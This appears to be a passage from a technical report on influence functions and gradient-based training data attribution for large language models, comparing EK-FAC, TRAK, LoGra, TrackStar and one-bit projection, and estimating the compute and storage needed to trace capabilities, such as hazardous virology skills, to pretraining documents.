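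$$\Lambda_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Q_A \otimes Q_S)^{\top}\, \nabla_\ell\big)_i^2\Big],$$

where $\nabla_\ell$ is the layer's gradient on sampled tokens.

The rest is arithmetic. The method adds the damping constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, rotates the query gradient onto the axes, divides each entry by its damped eigenvalue, and rotates the result back. If $V$ is the layer's query gradient arranged as a matrix and $\oslash$ means division entry by entry, the product with the inverse curvature is

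$$Q_S\Big[\big(Q_S^{\top} V Q_A\big) \oslash (\Lambda + \lambda)\Big]Q_A^{\top}.$$

Suppose that $A$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and $S$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1. K-FAC would estimate the curvature along the four combined axes as 12, 4, 3 and 1. But if large inputs tend to occur with small output gradients, the true value along the first axis will be lower than 12. Suppose EK-FAC measures 7, 5, 3 and 1 instead. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, which is 0.4 here, so the divisors are 7.4, 5.4, 3.4 and 1.4. EK-FAC therefore divides the first component of the query gradient by 7.4, while K-FAC would divide it by more than 12.

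A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature block has 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> entries. EK-FAC stores two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of axes and one eigenvalue per weight, or about 50 million numbers. At two bytes each, these take up 100 megabytes instead of 563 terabytes. That is still three times as much memory as the layer's weights. Bao and colleagues put the figure at 5.25 times for layers that are four times as wide on one side as on the other, which are common in language models. Grosse and colleagues saved memory by also splitting each layer into blocks for their largest models.

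A document contains many tokens, which complicates the factoring. The gradients from its $T$ tokens contribute $T$ times the curvature of one token if they are independent, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions for grammatical roles may be close to the independent case, while directions for the overall topic have long-range correlations. EK-FAC finds its axes as if the tokens were independent, but it measures the eigenvalues on gradients summed over the whole sequence, which corrects the size of the curvature along each axis but not the axes themselves. Any remaining error could matter for a capability tied to a subject, such as virology, because underestimating the curvature in a topic's direction exaggerates the influence of every document on that topic.

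The choice of damping also affects the ranking. With very heavy damping, the eigenvalues hardly matter and the method becomes a plain dot product of gradients. When Bao and colleagues traced facts in a model with 560 million parameters, their influence function beat the dot product with damping of 10<sup>−8</sup> or 10<sup>−6</sup>, but lost most of that advantage at 10<sup>−4</sup>. Even a small damping constant can be large compared with a layer's eigenvalues, so Grosse and colleagues scale theirs to each layer's mean eigenvalue.

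### The first use on large language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. In 2023 they applied it to four of Anthropic's research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier influence work had 300 million. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

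"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checks its influence scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the trained model responds locally to a change in the weight of a training example. For the 810-million-parameter model, it estimates this response by running many optimiser steps, and it makes the comparison on five queries. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. The paper does not repeat the check on its three larger models. This omission matters because the kind of document that ranked highest changed with model size. For a query about being shut down, the top 20 sequences for the smallest model merely shared short runs of words with the query, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model were related to its theme.

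Computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so the researchers searched only part of it. In some experiments they used TF-IDF, a standard search technique based on shared words, to pick 10,000 candidate sequences for each query. This filter can miss the most interesting cases, in which a model generalises from text that shares few words with the query, so for most experiments they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each. To avoid recomputing the gradients of these sequences for every query, they multiplied each query's gradient by the inverse curvature and compressed the result to a matrix of rank 32. Hundreds of these matrices fit in memory at once, so each sequence's gradient could be computed once and compared with all of them. The compression caused negligible error for single queries. It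 may work less well for a mean query gradient, because averaging many gradients can produce a matrix of much higher rank, but an evaluator with only one combined query has little need to compress it.

The scores were spread over many sequences. For the queries tested on the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence. In a separate analysis of eight queries on the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, the score at which adding one more copy of it would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. If the influence on even a single output is spread over this many documents, the top few hundred are unlikely to account for most of a capability.

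All of these scores describe pretrained models, but a developer worried about a hazardous skill will usually be examining a fine-tuned assistant. Bao and colleagues extended the formula to cover both stages of training. They take the query gradient from the fine-tuned model, multiply it by two inverse curvatures, one for the fine-tuning data and one for the pretraining data, and then take the dot product with the document's gradient in the pretrained model. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. In the two pairs of models they examined, it moved them by at most 8% of the length of the pretrained parameter vector, but longer post-training could well move them further.

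### TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Projection methods first compress each gradient from billions of entries to a few thousand, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. The compression discards some of the information in the gradient, which adds noise to the influence estimates.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, first approximates the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. This turns attribution into a problem about a linear model in which each document's gradient is its list of features. TRAK then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so documents with similar gradients still have similar vectors. If $\Phi$ is the table of projected gradients with one row per document, the matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the curvature and has only one row per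 projected coordinate. Finally, TRAK repeats the calculation for several models trained on random subsets of the data and averages the results. A developer who can afford only one pretraining run has to skip this last step.

Even the random matrix can be too large. To project the gradient of the 4,096 by 4,096 layer to 4,096 coordinates, a dense random matrix would need 69 billion entries. LoGra, which Sang Keun Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by projecting the two factors of the gradient separately:

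$$\sum_t (P_a a_t) \otimes (P_g g_t) = (P_a \otimes P_g)\, \nabla L_\ell .$$

Here $P_a$ shortens the layer's input, $P_g$ shortens the output gradient, and the sum runs over the tokens. If each goes from 4,096 numbers to 64, the result again has 4,096 coordinates, but the two random matrices have only 524,288 entries in total. The program doesn't have to build the full gradient, so the method is much faster and uses less memory.

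TrackStar combines a projection of this kind with several corrections. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, score a document by the cosine between two processed gradients:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \cos\big(G(z),\,G(q)\big), \qquad G(x) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(x)}{\sqrt{V}} .$$

The method first divides the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimiser already tracks during training. This keeps a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating, but it is a crude curvature correction that ignores interactions between parameters. The projection $P$ then reduces the gradient to 65,536 coordinates. $R$ is the curvature among those coordinates, and each side of the comparison is multiplied by $R^{-1/2}$ so that their product includes the full inverse,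 $R^{-1}$. As in LESS, taking the cosine removes the effect of gradient size.

Chang and colleagues pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million examples and 160 billion tokens. They computed an exact TrackStar score for every example, without first filtering for candidates.

One of TrackStar's corrections could cause problems when the target is a capability. Chang and colleagues found that many top documents only imitated the wording of their question template, so they computed $R$ mostly from the gradients of the queries. This reduces the weight of about 1,000 directions that the queries share, which helped them distinguish one fact from another within the same task. But questions about virology share a subject as well as a template, so the correction could also suppress the subject that the evaluator wants to trace. Computing the query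 part of $R$ from control questions in the same format but on a harmless subject should avoid this, though Chang and colleagues did not test it.

The cosine also favours documents that help the query a lot relative to their overall effect on the model, so a short note and a long manual can get the same score even if the manual helps the query far more. The sum of these scores therefore does not predict how much of a capability the model would lose if its developer removed the documents.

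Noise from the projection makes the ranking unreliable below a certain point. With a dense random projection to $k$ coordinates, the error in the cosine between two unrelated gradients is typically about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.004 for 65,536 coordinates. If the errors were independent across 365 million documents, the highest-scoring unrelated document would reach a cosine of about 0.023. A document with a real but smaller effect would be ranked among unrelated ones. If a capability depends on many slightly helpful documents, the ranking may obscure a lot of them.

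### Why capability queries suit a gradient index

A gradient index stores a compressed gradient for each document. Grosse and colleagues found that storing full gradients would not help, because loading them from disk takes longer than recomputing them. Their compression applies to the query gradients, so any new query requires another pass over the documents. LoGra and TrackStar compress the document gradients with random projections that do not depend on the query, so one pass over the corpus produces an index that can score any later query with dot products alone.

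An index of stored document gradients is useful for tracing capabilities because evaluators rarely settle on a query set at the first attempt. They may want to split it into halves, add questions in a new format, subtract a control task, or replace the plain loss with a margin between right and wrong answers. These changes affect only the query gradient, so testing a revised definition of the capability requires gradients for a few hundred or a few thousand prompts instead of hundreds of millions of documents.

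An index is specific to one set of trained parameters, so a developer has to rebuild it for every new model. It is also large. At two bytes per number, TrackStar's 65,536 coordinates per document take 131 kilobytes, or about 48 terabytes for all of C4.

### One bit per coordinate

Researchers have since tried to shrink the index without losing accuracy. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) choose which directions to keep instead of picking them at random, then store a single bit for each.

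The method first multiplies both gradients by the inverse square root of the curvature, so that influence becomes an ordinary dot product. In each weight matrix it keeps the 262,144 EK-FAC axes with the largest eigenvalues. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the gradients of about 10,000 sample documents vary most, and keeps the top 2,048, for example. For each document it stores only the sign of each coordinate and, for each weight matrix, the average size of the coordinates.

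For example, a document with coordinates (0.9, −0.3, 0.6, −0.2) is stored as the signs (+, −, +, −) and the scale 0.5. Its true dot product with a query at (2, 0, 1, −1) is 2.6, while the stored version gives 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2. Such errors tend to cancel when there are thousands of coordinates. Each sign takes a sixteenth of the space of a two-byte number, so the same storage can hold many more directions.

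For a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduces a document's gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes. The matrices that perform the final projection take up another 481 gigabytes, but all documents share them. Building the index took 0.247 seconds per document on one Nvidia B200 processor, compared with 0.278 for LoGra. The table compares storage for a model with 7 billion parameters and 224 weight matrices, assuming each number takes two bytes unless it is stored as a single bit.

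| Method | Stored for each document | Size |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | The full gradient | 13 GB |
| LoGra, 64 by 64 | 4,096 numbers per weight matrix | 1.8 MB |
| TrackStar | 65,536 numbers in total | 131 KB |
| One-bit projection | 2,048 signs and one number per weight matrix | 58 KB |

Heo and colleagues compared the methods with real retraining on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They computed the LDS with 100 subsets, each with half of the data. One-bit projection with 96 kilobytes per document scored higher than every rival compression method with 1,536 kilobytes. Removing the documents it ranked highest also damaged the model more than removing those the rival methods ranked highest.

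Retraining the larger models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured only how closely each compressed ranking matched that of uncompressed EK-FAC, using 1,000 candidate documents and 100 queries. They defend this substitute with their GPT-2 results, in which agreement with EK-FAC at the top of the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with LDS. But the substitute can't reveal errors in EK-FAC itself, and it may favor one-bit projection, which starts from EK-FAC's own axes. The researchers tried to rule out this advantage by giving two other methods the same curvature correction, and one-bit projection still did better.

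This kind of compression could work poorly for rare subjects, because it chooses directions that preserve the scores of the average document. If only a few thousand documents in a billion deal with a hazardous technique, the directions that distinguish them contribute almost nothing to that average, and the method may discard those directions. An evaluator who knows the subject in advance could include relevant documents in the sample that determines the directions, but this would make the index less neutral between queries.

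### Bergson and dattri-LLM

Two open-source libraries released in 2026 make these methods easier to run. Bergson, by Lucia Quirke and colleagues, stores full or projected gradients and includes versions of EK-FAC and TrackStar. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival library and compares it with Bergson, so the speeds below come from Bergson's competitors.

dattri-LLM gains much of its speed from the fact that a layer's gradient can exist in two exact forms. A program can keep the inputs and output gradients for every token, or multiply them out into a full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the separate factors take less space for documents shorter than 2,048 tokens. They also allow dot products without building the matrix, but the work grows with the square of the document's length. The library estimates the cost of both forms for each layer and operation, and uses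 the cheaper one.

Liu and colleagues report that their library, dattri-LLM, averages 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library. On four Nvidia H200 processors, its version of EK-FAC processed 83.9 sequences per second (512 tokens each) for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second for a 110-billion-parameter model. Bergson, a competing library, processed 0.5 per second at 7 billion parameters and ran out of memory at 14 billion. These tests are uneven because dattri-LLM projected each layer's factors to 64 dimensions, while Bergson computed the curvature in full. When both used full dimensions on a 410-million-parameter model, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds for one query and Bergson took 278. For 16 queries, they took 230 and 461 seconds. dattri-LLM is therefore faster when both use full dimensions, but most of the difference at 7 billion parameters probably comes from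 the projection.

### How far anyone has checked the accuracy

EK-FAC is often judged by how closely it agrees with more exact calculations of influence. Bao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.612 between EK-FAC's scores and influence scores computed with conjugate gradient, compared with 0.518 for LiSSA, 0.219 for the plain dot product and 0.013 for TRAK. These figures measure how well each method reproduces the influence formula, not how well the formula predicts retraining, so they are not LDS values. TRAK's result is especially hard to interpret because TRAK was designed to predict retrained models, not to reproduce this formula. The model was also tiny, with about 1.57 million analysed parameters. Leaving out the attention layers, as Grosse and colleagues did, lowered EK-FAC's correlation to 0.523.

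Liu and colleagues compared influence scores with the effects of actual retraining for models of up to 7 billion parameters. They continued training three pretrained models on 512 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles. They repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time and keeping everything else the same, and measured how the loss changed on 64 other passages. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, averaged over those 64 passages.

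| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC, projected to 64 by 64 | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 coordinates per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |

At 7 billion parameters, EK-FAC and TrackStar scores both correlate with a document's actual effect, but neither predicts it well. The difference between their correlations, 0.402 and 0.374, is too small to favour either method, since every correlation rests on the same 50 removals. Projection made no clear difference to EK-FAC's correlation on the two smaller models but lowered it on the largest of the three, so it may also have made the estimates less accurate in the 110-billion-parameter runs, which used the same projection. EK-FAC took 57 minutes to score 64 queries against only 512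 passages without projection, and about two minutes with it.

AdamW-influence did best because it follows a document's effect through each recorded step of training, including the optimiser's state. The test suits it unusually well because training lasted only 16 steps. Pretraining takes far more, and the method needs records from all of them. Its full version reached 0.845 on GPT-2, slightly above MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. Neither the full version nor MAGIC fitted in one processor's memory for the larger models.

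The short run makes the test easier for EK-FAC and TrackStar too. Both use the final parameters, which after 16 small updates are still close to their values when the model trained on each passage. In pretraining, a document may have had its effect hundreds of thousands of steps before the end. Chang and colleagues considered retraining their 8-billion-parameter model infeasible, so they trained the finished model for one step on a highly ranked document and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. This measures the document's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during pretraining.

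Above 7 billion parameters, the tests described here measure agreement with EK-FAC (up to 32 billion) or speed (up to 110 billion). Neither kind of test compares scores with retrained models. Liu and colleagues' queries also don't represent a capability, because each is the loss on a single ordinary passage. Averaging over a set of queries would improve the correlation if the errors on different queries were independent, because they would partly cancel. It would help much less if the errors came mainly from the curvature approximation, which all the queries share.

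## What it would cost to score a corpus of trillions of tokens

Ranking a corpus for a capability takes four steps: fitting the curvature, computing a gradient for every document, storing those gradients, and scoring each new query set against them. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report what each step required for OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They applied TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients, to a sample of 5.68 million documents (10.5 billion tokens) from Dolma 3, the model's training corpus.

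| Cost | Reported for the sample | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the curvature | 192 GPU-hours | Model size |
| Document gradients | 20,000 GPU-hours | Model size and corpus size |
| Storage | 8 KB per document, 44 GB in total | Number of documents |
| New query sets | 20 GPU-hours for gradients, then dot products on ordinary processors | Number of queries and documents |

Computing the document gradients took 99% of the GPU time in this table. Fitting the curvature takes little compute because a sample of the corpus is enough. Matlin and colleagues used 100,000 documents, and a much larger corpus would not require many more. The query gradients also take little compute because the four main benchmarks contain only 17,267 questions.

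### The least a full pass can cost

We can work out a floor for the document gradients by counting operations. In the forward pass, which computes the loss, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass does about twice as much work, because it has to pass the error signal down to the layer below and also compute the gradient of the weights. This makes six operations per parameter per token:

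$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

Training once on the same tokens takes the same number of operations, since it also needs a forward and a backward pass. The GPU-hours below are calculated from an assumed speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about 40% of the peak 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100.

| Model and data | Operations | Floor in GPU-hours |
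|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, the sample of 10.5 billion tokens | 4.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 306 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 160 billion tokens of C4 | 7.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 5,300 |
| OLMo 3 7B, 2.1 trillion tokens of web pages and PDFs | 8.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 61,000 |
| Assumed model with 50 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.2 million |

Chang and colleagues scored the entire corpus in the C4 row, so a complete pass is possible at that scale. They note that every step in their method needs resources in proportion to model size and corpus size.

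### Why the OLMo 3 study cost far more than the floor

Matlin and colleagues spent 20,000 GPU-hours scoring their sample, or 12.7 GPU-seconds per document, which is about 65 times the floor of 306 GPU-hours. At that rate, scoring all 1.26 billion unique documents in the corpus would take about 4.45 million GPU-hours and cost $13 million at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The web pages and PDFs alone, which make up 87% of the documents, would take about 4 million GPU-hours, compared with a floor of 61,000. On the same assumptions as the table, pretraining the model on its 6 trillion tokens takes about 175,000 GPU-hours, so scoring the full corpus at the study's speed would take 25 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

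Part of the gap arises because attribution software has to compute each document's gradient separately, compress it and write it to disk, whereas ordinary training adds up the gradients of all the documents in a batch as it computes them. Precision may account for another part. Matlin and colleagues list 32-bit precision for the gradient computation, and the H100's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. They also processed only 1,024 tokens at a time, and small batches tend to leave a processor partly idle.

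Most of this overhead is probably avoidable. Heo and colleagues also compute, compress and store a separate gradient for each document, and they report 0.0999 seconds per document for a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia B200. Their documents averaged about 500 tokens, so 2.1 trillion tokens would take about 117,000 GPU-hours at that speed. The B200's peak speed is slightly more than twice that of an H100, which explains only a small part of the 34-fold difference per token. Their timing excludes fitting the curvature, and they timed the gradient step on only 40 documents, so a run lasting weeks might well be slower. Liu and colleagues compared attribution libraries and showed that the choice of software also matters.

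The batch setting may also have affected which text was scored. Matlin and colleagues had truncation switched on, which suggests the software cut documents after 1,024 tokens. Health-related academic papers in Dolma 3 average about 4,900 tokens, so for a typical paper the gradient would cover the abstract and introduction but not the methods section. A search for the source of a laboratory skill would then miss the most relevant text, even in documents it had scored.

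Scoring each unique document only once saves computation with almost no loss of accuracy, because copies of a document have the same gradient under the final model. OLMo 3's developers repeated high-quality documents, so the 1.26 billion unique documents fill 3.87 billion places in the training mix. To estimate the effect of removing every copy of a document, the evaluator multiplies its score by the number of copies. Matlin and colleagues found the copies by document identifier, using a compact lookup table that can wrongly flag a new document as a copy. Its stated error rate is 0.1%, so it could have dropped up to about a million unique documents.

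### Storage and repeated queries

The storage figures in the OLMo 3 study are inconsistent. Matlin and colleagues report 8 KB per document, so an index of all 1.26 billion documents would take about 10 terabytes. But they also say that they compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 256 numbers, which take 1,024 bytes at 32-bit precision. At that size, 8 KB holds the gradients of only eight weight matrices, while they describe using all the attention and MLP matrices in the model.

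Heo and colleagues' figures imply 224 such matrices in OLMo 2 7B, the previous version of the model. If OLMo 3 7B has the same number, each document needs 229 KB, or 115 KB at 16-bit precision. The full index would then take 290 terabytes, or 145 at 16-bit precision, instead of 10. The published details are not enough to determine which figure is right.

Even a 290-terabyte index fits on fifteen 20-terabyte disks, which cost very little compared with millions of GPU-hours. With 57,344 numbers per document, the dot products for scoring a new query set against the whole corpus take about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, or less than half a second on one GPU at the assumed speed. Reading the index takes far longer. At 10 gigabytes per second, 290 terabytes takes about eight hours and 10 terabytes takes 17 minutes, but the evaluator can score many query sets during the same read.

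### A larger model

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The count of operations therefore depends on the active parameters. For an assumed model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the floor is

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations},$$

or 4.2 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 17 days. If the overhead were as large as in the OLMo 3 study, the same cluster would need about three years. The floor is within reach of a company that can train such a model, but it is still a second training run that produces no new model.

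Storage would grow too. At 2,000 tokens per document, the corpus would contain 10 billion documents. Heo and colleagues' one-bit method takes 115.6 KB per document for a 32-billion-parameter model, so the whole corpus would take about 1.2 petabytes. A mixture of experts might need more storage because it has many more weight matrices than a standard model of the same active size.

A developer could avoid the second pass by recording gradients during training. Liu and colleagues designed their library to capture each document's gradient from an ordinary training run, which already computes what this requires. However, a gradient captured early in training was computed with parameters the model no longer has, so it suits methods such as AdamW-influence, not the usual influence formula. The developer also has to choose this approach before training begins.

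### What each saving loses

Only some of the cheaper approaches below can still list every document that contributed to a capability. All the costs are lower bounds for the 2.1 trillion tokens of web pages and PDFs in Dolma 3, at the same assumed speed.

| Approach | Floor in GPU-hours | Does every document get a score? |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients, 7 billion parameters | 61,000 | Yes |
| Gradients for the last quarter of the layers | 31,000 | Yes, from part of the model |
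| Proxy with 1 billion parameters, trained and scored | 17,500 | Yes, from a different model |
| Activation probe on the 7-billion-parameter model | 20,000 | Yes, but for content, not influence |
| Language-model judge with 7 billion parameters | 20,000 | Yes, but for content, not influence |
| Pre-filter that keeps 1% of the text | 600, plus the filter | No |
| Sample of 0.5% of the text | 300 | No |

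Matlin and colleagues scored only a sample of the corpus. They divided the web pages and PDFs into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and took up to 10,000 documents from each. This method works well for comparing the average influence of different kinds of text. A proportional sample of the same size would have left 426 bins with fewer than 10,000 documents, and some with almost none. But this method can't produce a list of the documents responsible for a capability, because more than 99.5% of the corpus is never scored. The sample also excludes code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, which make up 13% of the unique documents and don't fit the web-based categories.

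The sample includes the smallest share of documents from the largest bins, and these include the bins that matter most for technical hazards. The bin for academic writing on health has 16.57 million documents, and the sample includes one in 1,657 of them. If 1,000 of these papers taught a hazardous virology technique, the sample would probably contain at most one of them. The sample includes all 436 documents in the smallest bin, technical documentation on social life.

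An evaluator could use the sample to find the bins with the highest average scores and then score every document in them. For academic writing on health, this second step would take at least about 2,400 GPU-hours. This approach would still miss influential documents in bins with a low average. For example, 100 highly influential pages in a bin of 10 million barely change the average, and a sample of 10,000 would most likely include none of them. It would also miss some documents because they were put in the wrong bin. The classifiers that Matlin and colleagues used got the topic right for 93.5% of a set of validation pages and the format right for 91.8%. If the errors are independent, about one document in seven is in the wrong bin.

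A lexical filter keeps documents that share words with the queries, while an embedding filter uses a small model to keep those with similar meanings. Both require far less computation than gradients. Running Matlin and colleagues' topic and format classifiers, built on a small embedding model, took 10,000 GPU-hours for the entire corpus. If a filter kept 1% of the documents, computing their gradients would take about 45,000 GPU-hours at the study's speed, instead of 4.45 million.

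These filters lose indirect evidence, meaning documents that help the model learn something without containing it. Chang and colleagues found that many of the documents with the most influence on a factual answer reinforced common names or the kind of answer the question called for, without stating the fact. A lexical filter would discard many of these. An embedding filter recovers paraphrases, but it still selects by resemblance, so it could miss a statistics tutorial that helps a model interpret virology experiments. Whether this matters depends on the purpose, since a developer who only wants to remove explicit protocols may not want the tutorial on the list.

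Evaluators can estimate how much a filter misses by computing gradients for a random sample of the documents it rejected. A sample of 100,000 documents would take about 350 GPU-hours at the OLMo 3 study's speed. If the sample's average score is well above zero, the rejected documents contribute a lot in total, although the sample can't identify most of the ones responsible. The sample could also miss very rare, very influential documents.

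A smaller proxy model can stand in for the target when estimating influence. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares a target model's attributions with those of proxies trained on the same data. Proxies from the same architecture family approximated the target's scores well, even when their sizes differed. Proxies with a mismatched architecture failed, even when they were also trained to imitate the target's outputs. The computation for scoring falls in proportion to the number of parameters, but training the proxy takes another pass over the data, so a proxy with a seventh of the parameters needs about two sevenths of the computation in total. Developers often already have smaller models from the same family, though these may have been trained on a different mix of data.

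A proxy scores every document, but it may rank the important ones too low. Hazardous capabilities often appear only in the larger model, and a proxy that can't do the task may learn from different documents. The kind of document that ranks highest also changes with model size, as Grosse and colleagues found with their shutdown query. Chang and colleagues report that influential documents are more likely to state the relevant fact when the model is larger and has trained on more data. Ranking documents with a small proxy could therefore miss some of the direct evidence that a large model uses. Zhang and colleagues got informative scores from untrained models, which suggests that some of the agreement between models reflects similarities between texts rather than shared skills.

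Computing gradients for only the last quarter of the layers halves the minimum compute, from six operations per parameter per token to three. The forward pass still has to run in full, but the backward pass can stop early. Leaving out the attention matrices in every layer saves much less, perhaps a tenth, because the error signal still has to pass through them. Every document still gets a score, but a document whose influence acts mainly through the omitted layers will rank too low. The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Bao and colleagues, who measured a modest loss when they left out attention in a very small model. The loss could be larger or smaller for a capability in a large model.

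Running a probe on a model's activations takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, and no separate gradients, so the actual compute should be closer to the lower bound. If the model's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, its average activation on a document takes up 8 KB at 16-bit precision. Storing these averages would let an evaluator apply new probes without another pass, but a short dangerous passage in a long document might change the average too little to be detected.

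A probe responds to a document's subject rather than its effect on the model. It therefore misses indirect evidence, as embedding filters do, and also selects documents that had no effect.

**Language-model judges.** A developer can also ask a language model to rate how much each document would help someone learn the skill. A judge with 7 billion parameters needs at least 20,000 GPU-hours, the same minimum as a probe. A judge with 50 billion active parameters needs at least about 146,000, more than twice the minimum for the gradient pass it would replace. Developers would therefore probably first run a filter that needs little compute and give the judge only the remaining documents, but the judge can't recover anything the filter discarded.

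Judges' ratings do not depend on the trained model, so a developer can collect them before training and reuse them for the next model, whereas the gradient index behind influence scores has to be rebuilt. But a judge recognises what a human expert would recognise, such as a protocol or a troubleshooting guide. It cannot tell that a model learned part of the skill from thousands of unremarkable pages. The two methods would be most useful together if a developer used the judge to remove explicit material, then used influence scores to estimate how much of the capability came from the rest.

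### Access to the corpus

None of these savings help an evaluator who doesn't have the training documents, because scoring requires the text of each one. Most developers release neither their corpus nor a complete list of its contents. Matlin and colleagues chose OLMo 3 because its developers had released the corpus as well as the model. They name only a few other suitable model families, including Pythia and models trained on the Common Pile. Many other developers publish their models' weights, but weights alone are not enough to attribute a capability to particular documents.

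Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion while looking for ways to work without the target model's weights or exact settings. They still assume full access to the training data, because without it there are no individual documents to score. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, as a sign that access may improve. An auditor could learn from such a summary which sources a developer used, but could not compute gradients from it.

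For most leading models, only the developer can run a full attribution. An outside auditor would have to work inside the company or rely on an index the company supplies. With an index, the auditor could test new query sets without seeing the training text, but would still need a way to confirm that the index covered the whole corpus.

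## What corpus-scale studies of trained models have found

Two research groups have traced skills of large trained models to millions of pretraining documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked individual passages by their estimated influence on the models' answers to simple mathematical problems and factual questions. Matlin and colleagues scored whole regions of OLMo 3's corpus for their influence on social and scientific reasoning, then tried to make the model forget the highest-scoring documents. Neither group pretrained a new model without the documents it had ranked highest, so their evidence comes from examining and slightly altering existing models.

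### Five million passages and eighty questions

Ruis and colleagues studied two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, that Cohere had trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens from that data, or about 2.5 billion tokens. The sample included several passages from every training batch, so its mix resembled that of the full corpus. They scored each passage with EK-FAC, using only the MLP layers, as Grosse and colleagues had done.

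The study used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning problems for each model. The researchers wanted to explain skills that the models had, so they tried 100 problems of each type and kept the types on which a model got at least 80% right. For the smaller model, these were two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and finding the slope of a line through two points. For the larger model, they were finding slopes and solving linear equations. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model answered half of them correctly.

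The query was the model's whole answer, including its working. A high score therefore means that a passage made the reasoning as well as the final number more probable. Scores tend to be larger for answers that carry more information, so to compare queries, the researchers divided each score by the answer's information content in nats, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to its answer.

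Base models follow instructions poorly, so Ruis and colleagues took the query gradients from instruction-tuned versions and the passage gradients from the base models. They treated the curvature of the fine-tuning stage as the identity matrix, so their scores correct only for the curvature of pretraining. The resulting error could be large if fine-tuning changed how a model does the task.

### Scores that carry over from one problem to the next

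For every pair of queries, Ruis and colleagues computed the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores. Problems of the same type had positively correlated scores in three of the four combinations of model and task. A passage that helped a model find the slope through one pair of points tended to help it with other pairs too. The correlations were strongest for slope problems on the 35-billion-parameter model. Scores were almost uncorrelated for most pairs of factual questions and most pairs of reasoning problems of different types.

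Slope problems also look alike, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers repeated the experiment with control queries that resembled the reasoning problems but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. When they examined individual pairs, some of the correlation seemed to come from how the working was formatted, but most of it seemed to come from the procedure.

This result matters for capability scores, because averaging over a query set only makes sense if the queries share something. Suppose that the scores on any two queries have correlation $r$ and equal variance. If we average the scores over $m$ queries, and then again over $m$ new queries of the same type, the correlation between the two averages is

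$$R = \frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

With $r$ at 0.3, 20 queries give a correlation of 0.90, so a different set of questions would produce nearly the same ranking. The correlation is only 0.29 when $r$ is 0.02. An average over factual questions is therefore mostly a merged list of sources for the particular facts in the query set. If a hazard consists of many separate facts, the evaluator needs queries that cover each one. A few dozen queries may be enough if the hazard is a single procedure.

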